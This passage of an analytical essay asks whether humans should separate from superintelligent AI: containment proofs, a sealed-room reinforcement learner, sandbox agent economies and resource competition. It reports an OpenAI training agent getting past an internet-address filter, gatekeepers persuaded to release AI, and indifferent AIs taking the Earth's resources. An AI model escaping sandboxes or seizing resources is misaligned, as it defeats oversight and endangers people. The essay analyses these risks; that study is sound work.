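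His answer meets the objection as a general claim about AI, but it causes difficulties for a leakproof simulation. A world in which minds have to cooperate, argue and keep promises needs a culture, and the easiest one to copy is ours. Copying it would give the AI the knowledge of human psychology that the designers were supposed to withhold. They could instead let a population of simulated minds develop its own culture. That would reveal less about us, but the designers would have to simulate a whole society, perhaps for many generations.

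Heylighen is more convincing about knowledge than about ability. An AI in a world with different physics could not learn how malaria spreads from its surroundings. It could still become much better than any human at mathematics or planning, and might learn about malaria quickly once someone gave it the facts. If Heylighen is also right about ability, this supports the separation argument less than it may seem to. An isolated AI would then be safe because it was not very intelligent, and anyone who wanted a superintelligence would have to end its isolation.

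### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) offer a mathematical argument against containment. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that correctly determines in finite time, for any program *R* and any input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans, and they prove that no such checker can exist.

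The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general method can do this. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted. The method would therefore be wrong about that program.

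Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the world so that this step harms nobody, and then does something that harms humans.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if *T* stops, so it harms humans if and only if *T* stops on *I*.
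4. A checker that could always tell whether the new program was harmful could therefore tell whether any *T* stops on any *I*, which is impossible.

For example, *T* could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To determine whether the new program will harm anyone, the checker would have to settle the conjecture, as well as every other question that someone could build into a program in the same way.

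To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They also assume that at least one operation available to it harms humans.

Their proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but some programs can still be checked. Anyone can see, for example, that a program that prints the number 7 and stops is harmless. The definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A cautious gatekeeper could block every program he couldn't prove safe. He would block many harmless programs, but if his proofs were sound, he would never let a harmful one through. The theorem is therefore an obstacle for people who want to let out only an AI's good actions, but not for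 people who are content to keep everything in, since they don't need a checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove particular programs correct, for instance in train scheduling, but only when the programs and their inputs are highly restricted. They argue that a superintelligence with powerful sensors, working on epidemics or climate change, could not be restricted in this way. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. They also acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

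Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that the impossibility applies to arbitrary programs, so designers should start with a few components that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This yields infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to be safe. Many neural networks already perform a fixed number of steps for each input, so they always stop. Someone could therefore, in principle, test such a network on all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. This is impossible in practice, because even a message of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits, and there are roughly 10^301 possible messages of that length.

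Melo and colleagues propose a filter as a more practical measure. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, provided that both programs always stop. But the judge needs a definition of what humans find acceptable, and they say that producing this definition is the main difficulty. Someone would therefore still have to specify human values, but in the filter rather than in the AI.

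Fox criticizes a different part of the mathematical case. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide a non-trivial question about programs if the answer depends only on their inputs and outputs. Fox argues that containment is not a question of this kind. Two programs might always give the same output, yet only one be contained, because the other briefly writes a secret in its memory where an observer could read it. He concludes that Rice's theorem does not apply, and that it remains open whether a general method could identify contained machines. His criticism does less to weaken the direct argument from the halting problem, and he still expects that no general method exists. One of his reasons is that people have talked gatekeepers into releasing them, which seems to be evidence about gatekeepers more than about what computers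 can decide.

### An AI whose goal ends at the door

Another approach allows information through the barrier but gives the AI no reason to exploit it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a reinforcement learner that runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room reads the AI's text output and types in replies and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time, but pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the AI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. A new episode begins only when an operator is back in the room and the door is locked.

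The AI's goal covers only the current episode. If an episode has *m* steps, numbered from 0, then at step *j* the AI chooses its action to maximize the expected value of

*r*_*j* + *r*_(*j*+1) + … + *r*_(*m*−1),

where each *r* is the reward at one step. Rewards in later episodes don't count. Nothing that the AI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode. Power over the outside world would come too late to be of any use to it.

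Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work would earn the AI 8 of the 10 available points. The AI also thinks of a scheme that would let it take control of its rewards after the operator leaves. The scheme could be worth 2 extra points per episode to an ordinary reinforcement learner expecting 1,000 more episodes, or 2,000 points in all. It is worth nothing to the AI in the room because, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, no causal path runs from the AI's action through the outside world to a reward it is trying to maximize. Cohen and colleagues present the design as an exception to instrumental convergence, since any power the AI sought would extend only to the room.

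The AI has to learn all this from experience, however, and it might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds, not the number the operator gives. The two beliefs fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has ever altered the memory, but under the first, events outside the room could matter to the AI. Cohen and colleagues therefore make it favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model's initial weight is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. They hope that a model that keeps track of the outside world during the episode will need extra cells, so the AI will favour one that treats the outside as frozen until the door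 opens.

They prove that, as *β* approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the AI will eventually settle permanently on models in which its actions cannot affect its reward by way of the outside world. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The room blocks every route by which information could leave while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The true description of the world is among the models that the AI considers from the start.
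- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the outside world affects the current reward uses more memory than the true model does.

The design cannot be built as it stands because it assumes that the AI starts with the true model among its candidates. The AI would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues say the design is "not remotely tractable". They hope designers could transfer its safety features to practical systems.

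The memory assumption is open to more doubt. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in a public collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that performed better than the median. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks. For instance, the widest layer had 8 units for a task with a 3-dimensional state and 1,600 for one with a 24-dimensional state, but another 24-dimensional task needed only 400. They also compared unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about modelling a room with or without its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

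The theorem also guarantees safety only after some unknown time, and until then the AI may use a model in which the outside world matters. A human mentor chooses the AI's actions in some episodes, mostly when the AI expects to learn a lot from watching, but in the others the AI acts on the model it currently finds most probable.

If the assumptions hold, the AI will in the long run earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues suspect it would do far better, because no human learns everything that can be learned from ordinary observations. Given enough data about cancer, they suggest, it might propose groundbreaking research without leaving the room. This is speculation, but it bears on Heylighen's objection because it suggests that an AI that reasoned well enough about what it was told might need much less contact with the world than we do.

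### Separation or alignment?

The closed room separates the AI from the outside world in only one direction. Outside events cannot affect the current reward, so the AI has no stake in how people use what it writes. But the operator leaves with that writing and may act on it, so the AI can still affect the world between episodes. In Turner's divided universe, by contrast, nothing the AI did could reach people.

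People outside could therefore still suffer from its side effects. Cohen and colleagues note that an AI asked for a solution has an incentive to give a convincing one, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They do not count this as a dangerous failure, so they think developers could keep adjusting the system until it worked. That is reasonable when the mistake is a bad proof that someone will catch, but less so when the answer is a drug with a delayed poisonous effect, which could harm many people even though the AI gained nothing from harming them.

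The operator is in a worse position than the people outside, because nothing separates the operator from the AI. The AI has every reason to seek control inside the room, and the operator is the source of its reward.

The barrier and the goal also depend on each other. If the AI cared about rewards in later episodes, it would have a reason to influence what happened after the door opened. If it cared only about the current episode but were not confined to the room, it could interfere with the outside world before the episode ended to increase its reward. In Chalmers's terms, the design combines an external constraint with an internal one. The internal constraint requires much less than value alignment, because the AI needs only a goal that stops at the end of the episode and need not value human life or even know what humans value.

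That is encouraging for the separation argument, since a limit on how far ahead an AI looks should be easier to specify than human values. But the limit is still a requirement on the AI's goals, and designers would have to make sure the AI had the limited goal and kept it. Cohen and colleagues can write the goal directly into their imaginary algorithm, but developers who produce an AI by training cannot. As Turner pointed out about the divided universe, training may produce a different goal from the one they intended.

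## What separation costs

Chalmers calls a truly leakproof singularity "impossible, or at least pointless". He argues that an AI that had no effect on us would be of no use or interest to us. If a sealed superintelligence worked out how to cure malaria, for example, nobody could be treated until someone outside read the answer. If a leakproof singularity is pointless, premise 3 of the separation argument is doubtful, since it says that cutting contact with an AI has smaller downsides than aligning it.

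The barrier is therefore only a small part of the cost. Suppose building a superintelligence costs 10, aligning it costs another 40, sealing it off costs 5, and an aligned one would be worth 100 to people.

| Choice | Benefit to people | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the AI, align it and share a world with it | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Build no AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the AI and separate from it completely | 0 | 15 | −15 |

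Alignment costs eight times as much as the barrier, but separation still ranks last because people also give up the 100 that the AI could have been worth to them. The numbers are invented, but full separation would rank below building nothing whatever the numbers were, because people would be paying for an AI and getting nothing from it.

Premise 5 says that what happens on the AI's side doesn't matter to us, so people who accept all five premises can't want to build a fully separated AI for what it would do there, such as filling a distant galaxy with art and science. For them, full separation makes sense only if the AI already exists or if they can't stop someone else from building it.

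Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can guarantee that a complex AI will meet a given standard of alignment in every situation it might encounter. If so, separation would be easier to achieve than guaranteed alignment, but so would building no AI at all. Großmann still regards alignment as an important way to control risk, and people who want something from AI will probably have to accept some risk whichever method they use. If they choose partial separation, what they give up depends on how much contact they keep.

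### How much an answer can carry

The shortest useful message is a yes or a no, which carries one bit of information and picks one of two outcomes. Each further bit doubles the number of possible outcomes, so *b* bits pick one of 2^*b*, and 20 bits pick one of 1,048,576.

Suppose a laboratory has a catalogue of about a million chemical compounds and wants one that kills a wheat fungus. A one-bit reply from a sealed AI can indicate whether compound number 7 works, while a 20-bit reply can identify the best compound in the catalogue. One-bit replies can add up to the same information if people ask enough questions. The laboratory could ask whether the best compound is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and 20 such answers would identify it.

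A misaligned AI could use the same 20 bits to name a compound that kills the fungus but also slowly ruins the soil. With one bit about compound 7, it could mislead the laboratory only about that compound. A longer message increases both the AI's usefulness and its influence because it lets the AI choose among more outcomes, whether it is friendly and wants the best one or unfriendly and wants the worst.

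The number of bits in a message depends on how many outcomes are possible, not on how much is at stake. A one-bit report that missiles are on their way could start a war, whereas millions of bits of dance music would probably do little harm. People could therefore limit the danger by asking only questions where a wrong answer would do little damage.

The laboratory could also check the answers. If only 1,000 of the million compounds pass every test it can run, the AI can choose only among those 1,000. This cuts its influence from 20 bits to about 10, while still saving the laboratory most of the search. The best case is a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. There is only one right answer, and anyone with a computer can confirm it by multiplying the factors, so the AI has no freedom except to refuse.

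An isolated AI therefore loses fairly little of its usefulness for some kinds of mathematics. It loses much more for work such as running a company or advising a government, where people often can't tell whether advice was good until long after they have followed it.

### Markets with a wall around them

Limits on messages suit an AI that answers questions better than they suit AI agents, which book, buy and negotiate for people. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers how separate these agents' dealings should be from the human economy. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy's permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside, and vice versa.

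In one of their examples, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The assistant that gave way can later spend that currency on something its user cares about more. Both users may be better off, but the accommodation is in the human economy, so even this small bargain needs a connection between the agents' economy and the human one.

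A completely sealed market would be a safe place for experiments, because nobody outside would lose money if agents learned to cheat one another there. But the agents also couldn't do anything for people outside, such as book them a holiday, and Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless.

If the boundary were fully permeable, agents could work for people wherever people do business, but their failures would reach people just as easily. Tomašev and colleagues take the "flash crash" of 2010 as a warning. Automated trading programs far simpler than today's agents are thought to have set off a collapse in share prices, faster than humans could react. They also cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. This could increase inequality considerably because software can make many deals quickly, and an advantage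 of 10 cents per deal adds up to $1,000 over 10,000 deals.

Between these extremes, a separate currency for agents could provide partial insulation, with humans overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. How well this works depends on how much of the economy passes through the sandbox. Suppose the agents' currency loses 90% of its value in a minute. Under the same safeguards, a household with 2% of its savings in the currency loses 1.8% of its savings, while one with half its savings there loses 45%.

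Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by default. Permeability results from many people's choices, so no single company or government controls it. Any business that lets its agents trade with customers adds an opening, while sealing the market would require businesses to coordinate. This prediction is based on incentives rather than measurement, but it fits the usefulness problem, because somebody gains from each opening. The group also treat alignment with users' preferences and values as a key condition for the widespread adoption of agents, so their partial barriers supplement alignment.

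### Cutting contact after the fact

When AI developers isolate their systems, they usually do so as a stage before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes testing models in sandboxes, then letting employees use them for practical work, and finally releasing them more broadly to people and organizations. The company relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned, and more on alignment as the model gains wider access. Separation temporarily substitutes for confidence in the model's values, but the company builds the model for the contact that follows.

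Some contact happens without anyone's permission. By October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

One incident led the company to cut contact that it had previously allowed. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run that was meant to be cut off from the live internet reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent had to identify a particular person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines. Those requests failed at first, but the agent then got out through a gap in the system that filtered internet addresses. The stored copy had kept the agent off the live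 internet but made its search results worse, which led it to look for a way around the restriction.

OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tools are the programs a model uses to act, for example to search the web or run code. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved.

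OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, when it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October, along with a policy of training those models without internet access. The block will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company still favoured the block in November.

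Separation is known to take mainly time and computing power. Business Standard reports that OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power on having AI agents search its training systems for weaknesses. An earlier slowdown gives a rough idea of what separation takes to maintain. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that stricter security for research had caused "great cost and delays". It put the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, or about 200 extra computer-hours for a job of 1,000. A barrier that might leak needs monitoring, even though monitoring is not itself a form of separation.

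Keeping a few connections open also took work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reduced the links between its training systems and the internet but kept some for performance measurements, logs and identity checks. AI agents it assigned to test these services found vulnerabilities in almost every one. The connections were there to run the training systems, not to let a model answer questions, and OpenAI had to either secure them or do without them.

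A company that expects to release a model can treat eleven days of lost training as a delay. The separation argument is about permanent separation, which would mean giving up the product, so we can learn little from this episode about whether a developer would accept that loss. The episode does show that a developer will accept some isolation when it doubts that its models are safe.

### Who pays and who is protected

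Whoever isolates an AI pays for it, but everyone is protected. Suppose ten companies each have a powerful AI. Isolating its AI would cost a company 20 in lost business. Each AI that isn't isolated exposes each of the ten companies, including its owner, to an expected loss of 5.

| | The other nine isolate their AIs | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| This company isolates its AI | Loses 20 | Loses 65 |
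| This company does not | Loses 5 | Loses 50 |

Whatever the others do, the company loses 15 less by leaving its AI in contact with the world. If all ten reason this way, each loses 50, when each would have lost 20 if all had chosen isolation. The table also leaves out everybody who doesn't own an AI company. They share the danger, but the companies don't count their losses.

Chalmers expects financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring constraints on AI. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed, in a discussion with him, that the US government would probably not try to prevent the creation of AI more intelligent than humans, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. One conversation before 2010 is weak evidence of what a government would do, but the same reasoning applies to isolating an AI, since an AI that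 nobody can use gives its owner no military advantage.

The result changes if an AI is dangerous enough to the company that owns it. If the expected loss from each AI were 25 instead of 5, isolating it would save its owner 25 and cost 20, so a selfish company would do it whatever its competitors did. OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors. But companies may disagree about how dangerous their systems are. The company that thinks its AI is safest has the least reason to isolate it, and if that company is wrong, everyone is exposed to the danger.

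Caution by nearly every developer may not be enough. Suppose that each of the ten companies has a 90% chance of keeping its AI isolated, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A single uncontained superintelligence could be as dangerous as several, so people might pay for nine working barriers and still get little protection if the tenth fails. The cost in Premise 3 must therefore include the cost of making everyone comply, even developers who would profit from refusing.

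### What people would give up

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people survive but have little or no interaction with the AIs. Either group, or both, might live in a virtual world of its own. He thinks many people would find this unattractive because it would be a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere.

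Isolated people need not lose anything they have now, and they could still do science and treat diseases as fast as unaided humans can. But if a child had leukaemia, the parents might know, or strongly suspect, that the AIs had a treatment. The ban on contact would apply to the parents as well as to the AIs, so somebody would have to stop the parents from asking for help. Separation would therefore deprive people of some freedom as well as the benefits of AI, and those who were ill or poor would probably give up the most.

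Sharing a world with superintelligence also has drawbacks, even if the AI is benign. Chalmers calls one option inferiority, in which people live alongside AIs as lesser beings. He doubts that this would work, because the AIs would almost certainly function enormously faster than we do, and he thinks living this way could greatly diminish the significance of our lives. He would prefer people to be the AIs' peers, even if the AIs valued human happiness above all else. He also suggests that living in the middle of an intelligence explosion could be bad for people because some intellectual pursuits would come to seem pointless.

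These worries count in favour of isolation. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a theorem might find it hard to continue if a machine could prove it in a few hours. If AI were kept separate, she could still be the first person in her world to prove it. She might suspect that a machine had already done so elsewhere, but she would never see its proof, and it wouldn't take her job. People who care a great deal about human achievement might reasonably accept slower progress in medicine to protect it, though it is harder to see why they should be allowed to make that choice for patients.

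Chalmers favours integration, in which we become superintelligent too. He thinks this would probably mean, in the long run, leaving our biological brains behind and moving our minds into computers, which is known as uploading. Whether that is better than isolation depends partly on what consciousness is. Functionalists think a system is conscious if it has the right causal organization, whatever it is made of, and Chalmers thinks they are closer to the truth. Biological theorists think no nonbiological system can be conscious. If they are right, a world in which everyone had uploaded would contain no conscious people, and isolation would be far better.

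### The welfare of a confined AI

The dispute about consciousness also matters for whether separation could harm the AI. If only living things can be conscious, sealing a computer program in a virtual world does not harm it. If functionalists are right, an AI confined there could have experiences that matter as much as ours. Chalmers points out that we have no "consciousness meter", so anyone who confines an AI may be unable to find out whether this harms it.

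This uncertainty complicates his plan for testing AI in simulations. He thinks switching off a simulation of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, so designers would have to slow it down instead. The inhabitants wouldn't notice, even at a millionth of normal speed, when one second of their experience would take about eleven and a half days of ours. A temporary slowdown therefore seems harmless in itself. A permanent one is harder to defend, because the inhabitants would miss almost all of their future, much as if someone had switched the simulation off.

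Measures that make a simulation safer could also make it worse for the AIs inside. Designers who want to hide all evidence of themselves have to keep the inhabitants ignorant of what their world is and why it exists. If the designers let a simulated society develop its own culture to avoid copying human culture, they may create a large population whose members spend their whole lives in a test they never agreed to take.

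Not every separated AI would be worse off, however. The AI in Turner's divided universe has half of everything and may do whatever it likes there. An AI also may not want company. Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to miss people if it had enough computing power and its own opponents, but a small sealed computer would frustrate it by limiting its resources. The harm depends on what the AI wants and what the barrier keeps it from getting, so a large territory could harm an AI much less than a secure box.

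Value alignment may also wrong an AI. Designers who shape its goals to suit humans decide what it will care about before it can have any say. This might seem worse than confinement, since a prisoner keeps his own desires. But if the designers choose the AI's first desires, they override no earlier ones, and an AI that wants to help people could be content to do so. If AIs can be conscious, assessing premise 3 requires comparing the possible harm of frustrating their goals with the possible harm of choosing those goals for them.

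The case against confinement is clearest for what Chalmers calls human-based AI: enhanced humans and computer emulations of human brains. He expects these systems to have the same basic values as the people they came from. An emulated woman sealed in a computer might miss her family and want to leave, as she would in any other prison. But people would have less reason to confine her than to confine an AI with alien goals, because her basic values would be human.

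## Living in different places on different resources

Some scientists argue that people and machines need such different things that the two will gradually separate on their own. If AIs preferred to live elsewhere, nobody would have to confine them or pay for a barrier. The separation would be partial, since light, heat and radio signals would still pass between them, but people would give up much less than they would by sealing AI off.

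### Why AIs might leave

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts that most AIs will move into space, which he describes as hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots. Space also offers far more resources than the thin layer of life on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects some AIs to remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to be more interested in the opportunities elsewhere. Their self-replicating factories would spread from the asteroid belt through the solar system and, within a few hundred thousand years, the whole galaxy.

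In the Edge essay *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) makes the same prediction more bluntly. He argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AIs will have the entire universe, so he expects AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares them to the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back there.

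The comparison weakens Tipler's argument, because people spread out of East Africa and many millions still live there. AIs could likewise fill the solar system and keep using the Earth. Tipler also expects AIs to be peaceful, because he thinks science depends on a free and non-violent exchange of ideas. That is a prediction about their values, so even he doesn't rely on distance alone.

Schmidhuber's version has a different problem. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech in which he said of the sunlight that now escapes into space, "It's not going to stay like that." If AIs go into space to collect the Sun's light, they might also collect the small part that reaches Earth.

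AI could also be located closer to us, on the Moon or inside the Earth. *The Moon Should Be a Computer* (Shams, 2025) suggests the Moon because the Earth cannot meet AI's energy needs indefinitely.

Machines could run many kilometres underground, in rock that people have little use for, but they would still share the planet's capacity to cool itself with the people above. Computers turn the power they use into heat, which would have to escape through the surface. Suppose the buried machines used 1% as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, which is roughly sixty times what humanity uses now. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so shedding 1% more heat would require a temperature about 0.25% higher, or about 0.7°C of warming at the surface. At 10%, the warming would be about 7°C.

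### Competing for a niche

In ecology, a population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it depends on. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. The principle of competitive exclusion generalizes his result: two species cannot coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits both.

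In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi applies this principle to people and AIs. He points out that the principle requires neither hostility nor a mind. Fifty thousand years ago there were at least five human species, and he thinks the other four disappeared because our ancestors occupied the same niche. Bardi expects people and AIs to compete mainly for land, which people use for crops and AIs would use for solar panels. In the extreme case, AIs would cover the whole planet with panels and nothing living would survive.

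Bardi considers a milder outcome more likely. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but they can't grow above a certain altitude, so grass there gets full sunlight. He thinks a similar "treeline" could separate people from AIs. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have ever lived, and worse in wet forests, under monsoon clouds and in the far north. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for humans.

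Unlike trees, however, solar panels still work on the wrong side of the line. A panel in Norway produces less electricity than one in the Sahara, but it still produces some. Bardi grants this, and relies on the better returns in space to keep AIs from putting panels on Earth. A panel in space at the Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre, with no night and no clouds, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. An AI with a limited number of panels therefore has a good reason to put them in space first. But an AI with factories that build more factories, as Schmidhuber imagines, could fill the best sites and then turn to the poorer ones.

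Even if Bardi is right, people would lose a lot. AIs might keep some equatorial land for mining and take most of the minerals that humans haven't already dug up. Bardi expects the human population to shrink and live partly by recycling the ruins of our civilization, perhaps without much industry.

### How separate is separate enough?

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations, a standard model in ecology, make the question more exact. Let *H* be the number of people and *A* the number of units of AI, where a unit might be one computer. Their growth rates at time *t* are

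d*H*/d*t* = *r*_H *H* (1 − (*H* + *αA*)/*K*_H)

d*A*/d*t* = *r*_A *A* (1 − (*A* + *βH*)/*K*_A).

The other symbols have these meanings:

- *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which people and AIs would multiply if they had unlimited room.
- *K*_H and *K*_A are their carrying capacities, the largest populations that each niche could support if the other population did not exist.
- *α* is how much of the human niche one unit of AI takes up, compared with one person. If *α* is 0.5, two units of AI displace one person.
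- *β* is how much of the AI niche one person takes up, compared with one unit of AI.

Stable coexistence requires that each population could recover from very small numbers while the other was at full strength. Suppose that only a few people are left and the AIs have reached their carrying capacity. The AIs then take up *αK*_A of the *K*_H places in the human niche, so the number of people can grow only if *αK*_A is less than *K*_H. By the same reasoning, a few AIs could multiply among a full population of humans only if *βK*_H is less than *K*_A. The conditions for stable coexistence are therefore

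*α* < *K*_H/*K*_A and *β* < *K*_A/*K*_H.

In the simplest case of competitive exclusion, the two populations use exactly the same resources in the same way, so *α* and *β* are both 1. The conditions would then require each carrying capacity to be larger than the other, which is impossible.

Now suppose that AI's carrying capacity is 1,000 times ours and that people have no effect on its growth, so *β* is zero. The AI population rises to *K*_A and stays there, and the human population settles at

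*H* = *K*_H − *αK*_A = *K*_H(1 − 1,000*α*).

People persist only if *α* is below 1/1,000. If the human niche has room for 10 billion people, there will be 10 trillion units of AI. At an *α* of 0.0005, each unit takes 1/2,000 of what a person takes. Together the units take up the room of 5 billion people, which halves the human population.

A level of separation that is safe with a small AI population may be fatal with a larger one. The next table keeps *α* at 0.0005 and changes only the size of the AI population.

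| AI's carrying capacity as a multiple of ours | Share of the human population that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 2,000 or more | None |

People would stay safe only if *α* fell as fast as the AI population grew. If AI's carrying capacity were a million times ours, *α* would have to stay below one in a million for anyone to survive, and below one in 100 million to keep 99% of the human population.

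These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *α* and the choice of unit is arbitrary. Counting AI in units half as large would double *K*_A and halve *α*, so only the product *αK*_A matters, which is the total amount of the human niche that AIs occupy. The model also assumes fixed carrying capacities and leaves out planning, and an AI that could plan might enlarge its own niche or attack people deliberately. Still, the arithmetic shows that humans might not survive even if most AIs lived elsewhere, because human survival depends on how much the remaining AIs take.

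### The Earth's share of the sunlight

AI's carrying capacity could grow far beyond 1,000 times ours because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R*, with an area of π*R*². The Sun's light spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance *d*, and that sphere has an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/*d*)² / 4.

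With the Earth's radius *R* at 6,371 km and its distance from the Sun *d* at 149.6 million km, the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy output. The Sun therefore puts out about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives.

Even AIs that used nearly all the Sun's energy would lose very little by leaving us our sunlight. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with solar collectors to catch nearly all the light. If AIs built such a swarm around the Sun and let the Earth's share through, they would lose less than half a billionth of the energy. In practice they might lose more, because light reaches us from every part of the Sun's disc. A shell of collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap of about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of its area to leave our daylight unchanged. Most of the light through the gap would miss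 the Earth, but collectors farther out could catch it.

Some people who are optimistic about AI conclude that it will leave us our sunlight. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an AI would need a motive to give up even a tiny share of its resources. His example was Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, applied to Arnault's fortune, comes to about $77, and he would not give a stranger $77 merely because he could easily afford it. Arnault does give to charity, but Yudkowsky's point concerns things that someone has no interest in. A rich man will buy a $77 cookie if he wants it, and his desire for it explains the purchase much better than his wealth does.

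Turner's divided universe shows why an indifferent AI would not spare us just because it would lose very little by doing so. The AI there ignored the human half because it could gain nothing from it, but in our solar system it can gain the Earth's sunlight. If all the Sun's light is worth 100 to the AI, the Earth's share is worth 0.000000045. The AI has no reason to give up even that much, so it takes the light and the Earth freezes. A moral scruple as strong as a human's would easily outweigh that gain, but the AI in this example has none.

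Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care would not need a large solar system to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### The years before departure

Unless people move industry into space first, AIs will have to start on Earth, where their early factories, power stations and rockets will use land, water and electricity that people also need. In the equations, *α* will be highest at the start and fall only as the AIs move out. Even if the AIs have left Earth in peace a thousand years from now, people will still have to survive the first fifty years.

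*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which a superintelligence might take all the Earth's resources and cover its surface with data centres and energy infrastructure. In a question session with Yudkowsky, published as *Transcript*, the podcast host Ryan Sean Adams asked why an AI wouldn't instead blast off to somewhere more interesting and leave us alone. Yudkowsky said that it could if it wanted to, but that it could colonize the universe slightly earlier if it first used all the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface.

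Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, gives the fuller argument in the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* He points out that an AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and living things, because it can use both. An indifferent AI would burn the forests if that yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It would also have reason to act quickly, because the sooner it starts, the more galaxies it can reach before the expansion of the universe carries them permanently out of range.

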